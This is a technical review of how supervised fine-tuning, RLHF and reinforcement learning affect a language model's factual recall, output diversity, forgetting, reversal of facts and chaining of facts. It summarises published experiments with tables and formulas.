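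Swapping hidden states between models is more informative. A state from the pretrained model almost always worked in the later model, but a state from the later model often failed in the pretrained one. Du and colleagues infer that later training keeps the old representations usable and adds new ones. This is consistent with easier access to old facts, but it doesn't rule out the addition of some new ones.

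The change in refusal was larger. Adding a certain pattern of numbers to a model's hidden states can make it refuse harmless requests. The instruct model refused all of them when given its own pattern, but only 8% when given the pretrained model's pattern. The pattern that separates true statements from false ones, however, worked almost equally well across models. This suggests that later training changes a model's willingness to answer more than its internal signs of truth, although the refusal pattern concerns harmful requests rather than unknown facts.

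None of this evidence compares an SFT checkpoint with the same model after RLHF. Meta trained its instruct model separately from the Tülu 3 SFT model. Judging a statement true or false is also easier than producing the missing name.

### How written reasoning helps with one-step questions

Reinforcement learning can also help recall by teaching a model to write before it answers. With reasoning, the chance of a given answer is

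$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{\text{reasoning}} P(\text{reasoning})\,P(\text{answer}\mid\text{reasoning})$$

Suppose a model gives the right name 0.1% of the time when it answers directly and 30% of the time when it lists some related facts first. If it lists those facts in one reply out of ten, it gives the right name about 3% of the time overall. That is 30 times as often as when it always answers directly, with no change in its weights.

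In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B with reasoning on and off. They drew up to 100 answers to each question in SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions, a set of 1,000 template questions. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both tests, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen3 on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. Reasoning therefore brings up answers that even many direct attempts would miss, which Yang and colleagues' training did not do.

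Breaking a problem into steps was not the main reason. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified need only one step, and the researchers found no evidence that the multi-step questions benefited more.

Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from producing more tokens, which lets the network do more computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the length of the original text. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so switching reasoning on does not explain the whole gain. On SimpleQA Verified, adding more filler raised accuracy up to about 2,000 tokens and then lowered it.

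The content of the reasoning matters too. The researchers extracted the facts the model had recalled while reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k and worked much better than filler of similar length. For example, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but the right one when shown its own list of the first nine.

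When a model gives only one answer, the content of its reasoning may matter less than this suggests. In a later experiment in the same paper, ordinary reasoning led to scores of 27.9% and 56.9%. If those figures are comparable with the earlier ones, meaningless filler produced more than three quarters of the improvement that ordinary reasoning did on both tests. The recalled facts seem to help most when a model gets many attempts.

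A prompt that asks for related facts can have a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues told models to recall related entities before answering, DeepSeek-V3's majority-vote score on PopQA rose from 43.0% to 56.9%. The score of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 51.3%, also to 56.9%. A prompt adds no facts to the weights, so much of the original gap between the two models must have come from facts that V3 had stored but failed to recall.

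The danger is that a model may invent the facts it lists. Gekhman and colleagues had another model check each fact with web search. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the listed facts were true and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions probably cause both kinds of error, so the researchers also compared replies to the same question. They plotted each question's success rate in replies with a false fact against its rate in replies without one, and found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. The effect is evidently much smaller than it appears in the raw figures. It could be smaller still, because some rates came from as few as ten replies, and random error in the rates without false facts would pull the slope below 1 even if there were no effect.

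Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions when the team kept only replies whose listed facts were all true. Rewarding accurate reasoning during training might have a similar effect, but the team did not test this.

### What less varied answers mean for rare facts

Making one answer more likely makes others less likely. This is harmless if the others are wrong, but RLHF rewards the answers people prefer, which may not be correct. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT and RLHF directly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it further with PPO and a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from each model. The RLHF model's summaries varied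 much less in wording and meaning, but there was no clear difference in how often they contradicted one another. A preliminary comparison of models trained to follow instructions also showed no meaningful difference in diversity, perhaps because the measures suit short texts.

Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty made summaries less varied, although it should preserve variety by keeping the model closer to its SFT version. The formula for the optimum therefore poorly predicts what PPO did in this case. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising the average reward pushes the model towards a few answers, and the penalty only counteracts this. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that, with a weak penalty and equal rewards for correct answers, even the optimum tends to concentrate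 on a few answers.

SFT can reduce the variety of a model's outputs more than later training does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured how much outputs varied in meaning at each stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, averaged over 15 tasks. The table gives each change as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
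|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO removed over a third of the variety that the Instruct model still had after SFT, but very little from the Think model. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model left 93% of its variety.

Some of the lost variety was mistakes. On school mathematics problems, the pretrained model was right in 56% of single attempts and the finished Think model in 93%, yet both solved nearly all the problems within 16 attempts. On an instruction-following test, by contrast, 83% of the loss remained when the researchers counted only correct answers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* also reports that preference-trained models use less varied words and sentence structures, but that the results change when only good answers are counted.

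For a factual question, the effect of reinforcement learning depends on which answer the reward favours. Suppose an SFT model gives the right name 10% of the time, and the reward model scores a false but more familiar name one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy gives the right name only about 1.5% of the time. The fact is still in the weights, but the chance that it appears at least once in 16 samples falls from 81% to 21%.

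In theory, rewarding correctness can't lower the total probability of correct answers to a training question in this way, but it may do so for other questions. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes pass@k as often falling under such training even as pass@1 rises. Yang and colleagues didn't see this in their factual tests, where the trained models' lead shrank but they didn't fall behind.

The order of training stages could also matter. If preference training has cut the probability of a correct name from 10% to 1.5%, the chance that the name appears in a GRPO group of five answers falls from 41% to 7%, so later training that rewards correctness has far fewer chances to reinforce it. Kirk and colleagues did not test factual questions, so it remains unknown how often RLHF suppresses correct answers in this way. Sampling a few hundred closed-book answers per question from an SFT checkpoint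 and from the RLHF model trained from it would measure this.

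## Does reinforcement learning forget fewer facts than supervised fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning adjusts weights that a model also uses for other tasks, so training on one task can make it worse at another. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind *catastrophic forgetting* and usually measure it as a drop in a test score. A model may fail to recall facts it still stores, so a lower score doesn't prove that it has lost them.

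In *Knowing but Not Saying*, medical SFT made Llama 3.1 8B fail many TriviaQA questions that it could still answer with a better prompt. Its MMLU score stayed level or rose slightly, so a researcher who checked only MMLU would have missed the drop on TriviaQA.

Most comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning also report only total scores, which can hide losses that gains elsewhere cancel out. If a model stops answering 80 questions in 1,000 correctly and starts answering 90 others correctly, its score rises by one percentage point. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) therefore counts losses and gains separately. Forgetting was low to moderate when either method started from a pretrained model, but results were mixed with larger amounts of training on instruction-tuned models.

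### The alignment tax

The early evidence on human feedback is unfavorable to reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made their models worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests, a loss they called an *alignment tax*. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with solved examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better, but the tests use different scales.

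| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about a passage) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

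On four of the five tests, the PPO model scored 8 to 14 points below the SFT model. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of PPO, because the SFT model in the table was trained for 16 passes through the demonstrations, while PPO started from a version trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in.

The last column shows the repair, which Ouyang and colleagues call PPO-ptx. It adds a pretraining term to the RLHF objective:

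$$J_{\text{ptx}}(\theta) = J_{\text{RLHF}}(\theta) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

Training combines predicting ordinary text with increasing the reward model's score, and $\gamma$ sets the weight on text prediction. Adding text prediction removed most of the performance losses and barely changed labellers' preferences.

Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength didn't restore the SQuAD and DROP scores, and it reduced the reward considerably. The penalty compares the old and new models only on the prompts used for reinforcement learning, so it doesn't directly control how the model translates a French sentence. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues formally that a penalty on the new task preserves performance on an old task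 only if the two tasks' data are similar enough.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tried a less demanding repair: averaging the model's weights from before and after preference training. They repeatedly fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on whichever of its own answers a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading and translation scores fell. Averaging gave a better compromise between reward and old skills than nearly all the alternatives they tried, and it beat mixing in pretraining text on two of three benchmarks. A refined version, which varies the averaging proportions by layer, raised the reading score of Zephyr-7B-β, a DPO model, from 37.5 to 38.9 without making its chat replies worse. Harmon, however, found that merging models doesn't reliably prevent forgetting.

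The alignment tax is poor evidence about factual recall because the tests used to measure it depend little on recalled facts. SQuAD, DROP and QuAC provide the passage that contains the answer, and the translation test provides the French text to translate. The three reading tests also score an answer by its overlap with a short reference, so a model that has learned to write fuller replies could lose points even if it understands the passage just as well.

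### Comparing models that learned equally much

Later experiments, which mostly reward correct answers, favour reinforcement learning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks.

A run that learns more of the new task may also change the model more, so comparing one run of each method could mislead. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the ones that scored best on old tasks at each level of new-task accuracy. At equal new-task accuracy, the GRPO models kept nearly all of their performance on old tasks, while the SFT models lost much more. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with large losses elsewhere. SFT on the chemistry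 questions produced the same trade-off in larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task's prompts. A curve based on this divergence alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

A toy experiment separates the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the divergence. The researchers trained a small network on images of clothes and handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it to say whether a digit was even or odd. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so the network could solve the task in many ways. The researchers measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at recognising clothes.

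Suppose that, when shown a 6, the network initially gives each of the five even labels a probability of 16% and each odd label 4%. Reinforcement learning only has to move the odd labels' 20% to the even ones. The perfect solution closest to the starting distribution gives each even label 20%, and its divergence from that distribution is $\ln(1/0.8)$, or about 0.22. One of the SFT datasets labelled every even digit "0". A network that learns this perfectly is no more accurate than the closest solution, but its divergence is $\ln(1/0.16)$, or about 1.83.

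The researchers also built an SFT dataset from the closest perfect solution for each image. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting therefore depended on which solution the network learned, and reinforcement learning's advantage was that it tends to find a nearby one.

The same reasoning suggests a smaller advantage for short factual answers. Suppose a model correctly names George Eliot in 10% of its answers to a question, including 2% that give only the name. Always answering correctly requires a divergence of at least $\ln(1/0.1)$, about 2.3, while always giving only the name requires about 3.9. A long mathematical solution can be written in far more ways, and the SFT solutions in *RL's Razor* came from DeepSeek-R1, whose exact wording the smaller model would almost never have produced.

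### Fresh answers or the KL penalty?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Llama and Qwen instruct models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), MMLU or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. They then measured the average loss in score on the other two tasks, as well as on a mathematics test and two safety tests. The answers used for SFT came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

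| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

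SFT learned more than GRPO in three of the six rows, but forgot more in all of them. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but kept SFT from reaching its best score on the new task.

Removing the KL penalty made little difference except when Llama models trained on IFEval, so the penalty was not the main reason for GRPO's advantage. GRPO's way of weighting answers was not essential either, since REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, learned less but also forgot far less than SFT.

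Fresh answers mattered much more. SFT on correct answers that the model had produced before training still caused severe forgetting, but forgetting was mild or absent when the researchers drew new answers at the start of each pass through the data. *RL's Razor* likewise reports that, on its chemistry task, training only on fresh correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO did. SimPO, a relative of DPO, forgot about as much as SFT when trained on fixed pairs of right and wrong answers from other models. DPO on other models' answers may carry the same risk.

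The link between forgetting and KL divergence looks weaker outside *RL's Razor*. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52, which explains only about 27% of the variation. When they trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on MMLU, SFT on the model's own earlier answers produced less divergence than SFT on the larger model's answers (3.0 against 9.2) but slightly more forgetting (14.0 points against 11.9). *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports no association between divergence and old-task accuracy under GRPO. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderately positive on one dataset and often negative on another, although each figure came from only six models. Divergence on the new task is a useful warning sign, but a developer would still need to test the old skills.

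### Two peaks

SFT and reinforcement learning can both be described as bringing a model $\pi$ closer to a target distribution $\pi^*$, but they measure the distance in opposite directions:

$$\text{SFT: } D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi)=\sum_y \pi^*(y)\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)} \qquad \text{RL: } D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The SFT version, *forward KL*, is large when the model gives little probability to something common in the target. *Reverse KL* is large when the model often produces something rare in the target. Suppose the target gives 49.5% probability to an old behaviour, 49.5% to a new one and 1% to something in between. One model gives all three equal probability, and another puts 98% on the new behaviour and 1% on each of the others.

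| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Nearly all on the new behaviour | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the model that covers both peaks, while reverse KL is lower for the one that has almost abandoned the old behaviour. People therefore often expect reinforcement learning to forget more than SFT.

Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves. When the model was a single curve on the old peak, reverse KL forgot more than forward KL, as usually expected. By the time the model had learned the new peak, it had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old one under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL. The result changed when the model started with two curves, one on the old peak and a spare one nearer the new peak. Reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new peak and left the other curve largely intact. Forward KL drew probability away from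 the old peak, losing 0.12 of the overlap, and at a lower learning rate it failed to reach the new peak. A pretrained model can already do many things, so two curves are probably the better analogy. But when the researchers moved the new peak farther from the spare curve, reverse KL began to forget as well.

The choice of target matters as much as the direction of the KL. Let $w$ be the share of probability on the old peak, and assume the peaks don't overlap. SFT on new examples alone has a loss of $-\log(1-w)$ plus a constant, which is lowest at $w=0$, so the old behaviour disappears. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples show the old behaviour, the loss becomes $-\lambda\log w-(1-\lambda)\log(1-w)$, which is lowest at $w=\lambda$. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives this result and shows that reverse KL keeps the old peak when the target includes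 it. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that comparing this case with SFT on new examples alone gives the two methods different targets, since only the reverse-KL target includes the old behaviour. Real reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does include the old behaviour in its target, because the optimum multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward.

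The analogy is limited because a mathematics problem and a question about *Middlemarch* are different prompts to a language model, so their answers don't compete for the same probability. Training on one affects the other only through shared weights, which the two curves don't represent.

### When reinforcement learning forgets

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, studied models that process images as well as text. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with rewards only for reasoning, its score on a visual perception task fell by 7%. Mixing general tasks into the training prevented the loss. MiMo-VL, another company's model, stayed close to its SFT scores after reinforcement learning, which Phan and colleagues attribute to its wider mix of rewards.

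Models can also forget what they learned earlier in the same reinforcement learning run. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks mathematics and coding problems through GRPO runs and finds that models become unable to solve some problems they had learned to solve. Replaying earlier successful answers often helped.

Reinforcement learning sometimes restores accuracy that a model lost during SFT. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained models on a card game in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a second test. A Llama model's accuracy under the changed rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of SFT and then declined, while its accuracy under the original rule kept improving. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, recovered some of the lost accuracy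 but never exceeded the SFT peak, and it helped only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. A rise in accuracy after reinforcement learning may therefore mean only that SFT had gone on too long.

### How much of this concerns facts?

Very little of the evidence on forgetting measures factual recall. Of the six benchmarks in *RL's Razor*, HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense, IFEval tests instruction-following, HumanEval tests programming, and TruthfulQA mostly tests whether a model repeats misconceptions. Only MMLU depends heavily on stored facts, and it offers the answer among four options. MMLU is also the only knowledge test in *Retaining by Doing*. The largest loss from supervised fine-tuning in that paper, 38.5 points, came after training on MMLU itself, so it was measured only on tests of instruction-following, arithmetic, mathematics and safety.

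Studies of the models' internal workings also favour reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. The reinforcement learning model scored 0.94 and an equally accurate SFT model scored 0.56, where 1 means that the paragraphs kept the same relations to one another. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on science questions preserved more of the original model's *circuits*, the groups of components that work together on a task, than SFT did. Neither measurement shows whether the models could still answer questions about the paragraphs.

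The closed-book evidence is mixed. When Yang and colleagues trained models on trivia and tested them on other facts, SFT lowered three of twelve scores and reinforcement learning lowered two, none by much more than a point. But these models were trained to answer factual questions, so we can't infer from the experiment how mathematics training affects recall of trivia. In the Olmo 3 models, a final stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and chat lowered PopQA scores, though probably in part because it changed how the models answered.

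When the reward is for correct answers, reinforcement learning probably causes a model to forget fewer facts than SFT on another model's answers, though this is unproven. The case is much weaker for human feedback. InstructGPT's PPO stage used answers sampled from the current model and a KL penalty, yet the model's scores still fell more than the SFT baseline's on four of five tests. Sampling from the current model keeps each training step small, but rewarding a different style of reply can still change the model a lot over many steps.

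## Does later training help a model reverse facts and chain them?

A model that can recall a fact may still fail when asked for it in reverse, or when the answer depends on several facts. Researchers have tested models on reversing facts, finding items in a hierarchy and chaining facts. None of the main experiments compares SFT alone with SFT plus human feedback, and only the chaining experiments include a controlled comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning.

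### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that needs "B is A". They invented people with unique descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, which had been pretrained but not post-trained, on 30 such facts with the name first and 30 others with the description first, each in 30 wordings.

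| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When given a description from the name-first set, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and a question-and-answer format didn't help, nor did adding facts that appeared in both orders to show the general pattern. Yet models could easily reverse a fact in the prompt, so they were capable of the inference. The fine-tuning worked like SFT and taught each fact in only one direction.

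A second test used real people. GPT-4, which was trained with RLHF, named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time. Berglund and colleagues then took the 1,573 parent-child pairs it had got right and asked it to name each parent's famous child. It did so for 33% of them, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as success. For example, it knew that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't name her son.

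RLHF could have contributed to this result by making GPT-4 reluctant to discuss private individuals. But pretrained Llama models, with no instruction tuning or RLHF, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. So the asymmetry exists before later training begins. The test doesn't show whether later training makes it larger or smaller, because GPT-4 and Llama differ in many other ways.

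### Why predicting the next word has this effect

For a sentence that gives a name and then a description, the next-token loss is

$$-\log p(\text{name}) - \log p(\text{description}\mid\text{name})$$

Training lowers the loss by making the description more probable after the name, but it does not reward the model for producing the name after the description. A person who learns one direction can work out the other. A network computes its answer to each prompt separately, so an update that improves one answer does not necessarily affect the other.

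Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested this explanation with GLM, a family of models that can learn by ordinary next-token prediction or by *blank infilling*. In blank infilling, the model fills a gap using the text on both sides, so it sometimes has to produce a missing name from the description that follows it. The researchers trained the models on Berglund and colleagues' descriptions of invented people, which always put the name first.

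| Model | Training objective | Name to description | Description to name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 2B | next token | 69% | 0% |
| GLM 2B | blank infilling | 72% | 88% |
| GLM 10B | next token | 72% | 0% |
| GLM 10B | blank infilling | 63% | 74% |
| Llama 7B | next token | 67% | 0% |
| Llama 13B | next token | 59% | 0% |

Changing only the objective took the same model, on the same facts, from complete failure to 74–88%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, got a similar result by changing the text instead. They added a copy of each training text that reversed the word order but kept names intact. On invented biographies, this raised the model's accuracy at naming a person from 0% to 99% when it was given six details. Given only a birth date, the model still failed almost every time.

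*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found little evidence that blank infilling gives a model a single stored fact that it can recall in either direction. In the paper's tests, a model learned to reverse a fact only if training had required it to predict the entity that answers the reversed question. The model's internal representations were consistent with the fact being stored twice, once for each direction.

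If this is right, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning have the same limit. Any of them could teach a model to answer "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" by making "Tom Cruise" more probable after that question, although reinforcement learning could do so only if the model already produced the name sometimes. But learning that answer should not teach the model to reverse other facts. Later training could still help by teaching the model a way around the problem.

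### Recognising an answer and producing it

WikiProfile, the test that separates encoded facts from recalled ones, includes questions about each fact in both directions. Calderon and colleagues found that, without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed Wikipedia's order and 74% when the question reversed it. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. The gap is far smaller than the one for facts about invented people, probably because pretraining text states many real facts in both orders.

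In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. The multiple-choice result has another possible explanation. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options, the model can start from "Oasis" and use the fact in the direction it learned, from band to venue. This explanation requires only a one-way link and fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' results better.

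Thinking raised GPT-5's recall by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2. A model that can write before answering may be able to list likely bands and check each one, turning an open question into something like multiple choice. The improvement comes from the text GPT-5 writes before answering, but without an SFT checkpoint to compare, we can't tell whether reinforcement learning taught it to use that text well.

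### Finding a code in a hierarchy

Medical codes form a tree. A model can work out what procedure code 57.95 means by recalling the chapter, then the group from 57.0 to 57.99, and then the entry itself, replacement of a urinary catheter. Zhang and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning did better than SFT in a controlled experiment on held-out facts, also compared released models on multiple-choice questions about such codes. They used three prompts, asking the models to give the answer alone, to give an answer and an explanation, or to walk through the hierarchy before answering.

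| Model | Answer alone | With explanation | Through the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (instruct) | 54.1 | 63.2 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 77.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, instruct | 52.6 | 59.5 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 79.4 | 80.5 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, distilled from R1 | 37.5 | 38.0 | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruct | 37.9 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning | 48.2 | 51.3 | 50.5 |

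DeepSeek-R1's lead over DeepSeek-V3 shrinks from 23.7 points to 7.5 when the prompt describes the hierarchy. As on PopQA, much of the gap (about two thirds here) came from facts that V3 had stored but didn't recall when it answered immediately. The 23.7-point comparison is also uneven, because a reasoning model normally writes out its reasoning even when the prompt asks only for the answer.

The role of writing is clearer in DeepSeek-V3.1, a single model whose reasoning mode users can switch on or off. The 26.8-point gap between the two modes can't come from different weights, and telling the model to go through the hierarchy removes the whole gap.

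Writing at length isn't enough, however. The distilled Qwen model, trained with SFT, writes much like DeepSeek-R1, yet it scored 10.7 points below the reasoning version of the same pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues read 40 of its wrong answers and found that in 80% of them, the model used self-correcting phrases such as "wait" but kept its first guess. This is the closest comparison between SFT alone and reinforcement learning, but the two versions also differ in their training data.

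To see whether the advantage grows with the length of the search, Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 and R1 two patent codes and asked for the lowest category that contains both. The depth of a question is the total number of steps from the two codes up to that category. They scored the path as well as the answer:

$$\text{path score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_1 + \frac{\text{longest run of correct categories in the right order}}{\text{number of categories in the true path}}\right)$$

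$F_1$ is the harmonic mean of the share of listed categories that are correct and the share of correct categories that the model listed. The "run" may have gaps. If the true path has four categories and a model lists three of them in order plus a wrong one, both terms and the score are 0.75. If the model also swaps two of the correct ones, the second term falls to 0.5 and the score to about 0.63.

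At depth 2, the instruct model scored 0.865 and the reasoning model 0.725. The reasoning model led from depth 4 onwards, and its lead at depth 6 was 0.107. Each depth had only 20 questions. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of a difference would be about 0.1, so the lead at depth 6 could easily be chance. The steady shift toward the reasoning model as depth increased is better evidence, and a second test using category names from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, showed a similar pattern.

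These released models differ in more than reinforcement learning. Comparing them is also a poor way to measure the effect of human feedback, because instruct models have usually had preference training too.

### Chaining two facts without writing

A *two-hop* question, such as "In which county was the author of *Middlemarch* born?", needs two look-ups. A model can write "George Eliot" before answering, or it can try to do both look-ups internally.

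Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used SFT to teach four instruct models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, facts about 693 invented couples. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 couples, the training data also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models then had to answer the same question about the other 243 couples.

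The models chained two facts well when they wrote out the steps. When they didn't, they did no better than chance, although they could recall each fact separately. One possible cause is that the network stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first. Because a prompt passes through the layers in a fixed order, the network would then be past the second fact by the time it had retrieved the first. Balesni and colleagues forced Llama to store the facts in the right order, but it still failed to chain them without written steps.

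They suggest instead that training on the first fact teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while the second look-up needs it as an input, and the two internal forms don't match. Writing the name down solves this by turning the output into an input. Like the reversal curse, this mismatch would follow if a model stored facts as one-way look-ups.

The models could sometimes chain facts silently when both appeared in the same training document. Llama also answered about 20% of questions correctly when one fact was new and the other came from pretraining. For example, the new fact might be that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, and the old one that Martin Odersky created Scala. Llama recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so perfect chaining would have scored about 65%. Balesni and colleagues applied SFT to models that had already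 had some post-training. They did not try reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reward would improve silent chaining.

### Rewarding correct chains

The closest comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning on chains is by Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*. They started with a pretrained Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained it on invented biographies. Some facts were available only from this training and others only in the prompt, and the test questions combined both kinds in chains of two to five facts. For instance, the prompt might state that Amina Khan edits a magazine, and the model would have to remember who her business partner is and what he does. The models always wrote out their steps.

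The table shows accuracy on three kinds of chain: types that appeared in training, new combinations of familiar relationships, and chains with a relationship that no training question used. "Single-source" questions require either remembered facts or facts from the prompt, but not both.

| Training | Familiar chains | New combinations | New relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on single-source questions | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
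| SFT on mixed chains | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |
| SFT on both together | 80.1 | 62.9 | 43.3 |
| SFT on single-source questions, then RL on mixed chains | 73.1 | 60.9 | 50.9 |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise the contrast between 18.4% for SFT on mixed chains and 50.9% for reinforcement learning. The model in the third row is a fairer baseline because it also practised the separate skills. Reinforcement learning scores 7.6 points higher than that model on new relationships, but 7.0 points lower on familiar chains and 2.1 points lower on new combinations. Much of SFT's apparent weakness therefore came from its training data.

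Reinforcement learning with the same rewards improved the model much less on new kinds of chain when the model had practised only remembered facts or only facts from the prompt during the earlier SFT.

Cheng and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning created a new skill rather than only making existing answers more likely. Their evidence is that the trained model kept a clear lead over its SFT starting point even with 512 samples per question. For single facts, Yang and colleagues found that such a lead had mostly disappeared by 256 samples. But on chains of facts, a lead can last even if training only makes each step more likely. If a model gets each of four steps right 20% of the time, it completes the chain in 0.16% of attempts and has a 56% chance of doing so at least once in 512. Raising each step to 80% makes success within 512 attempts almost certain.

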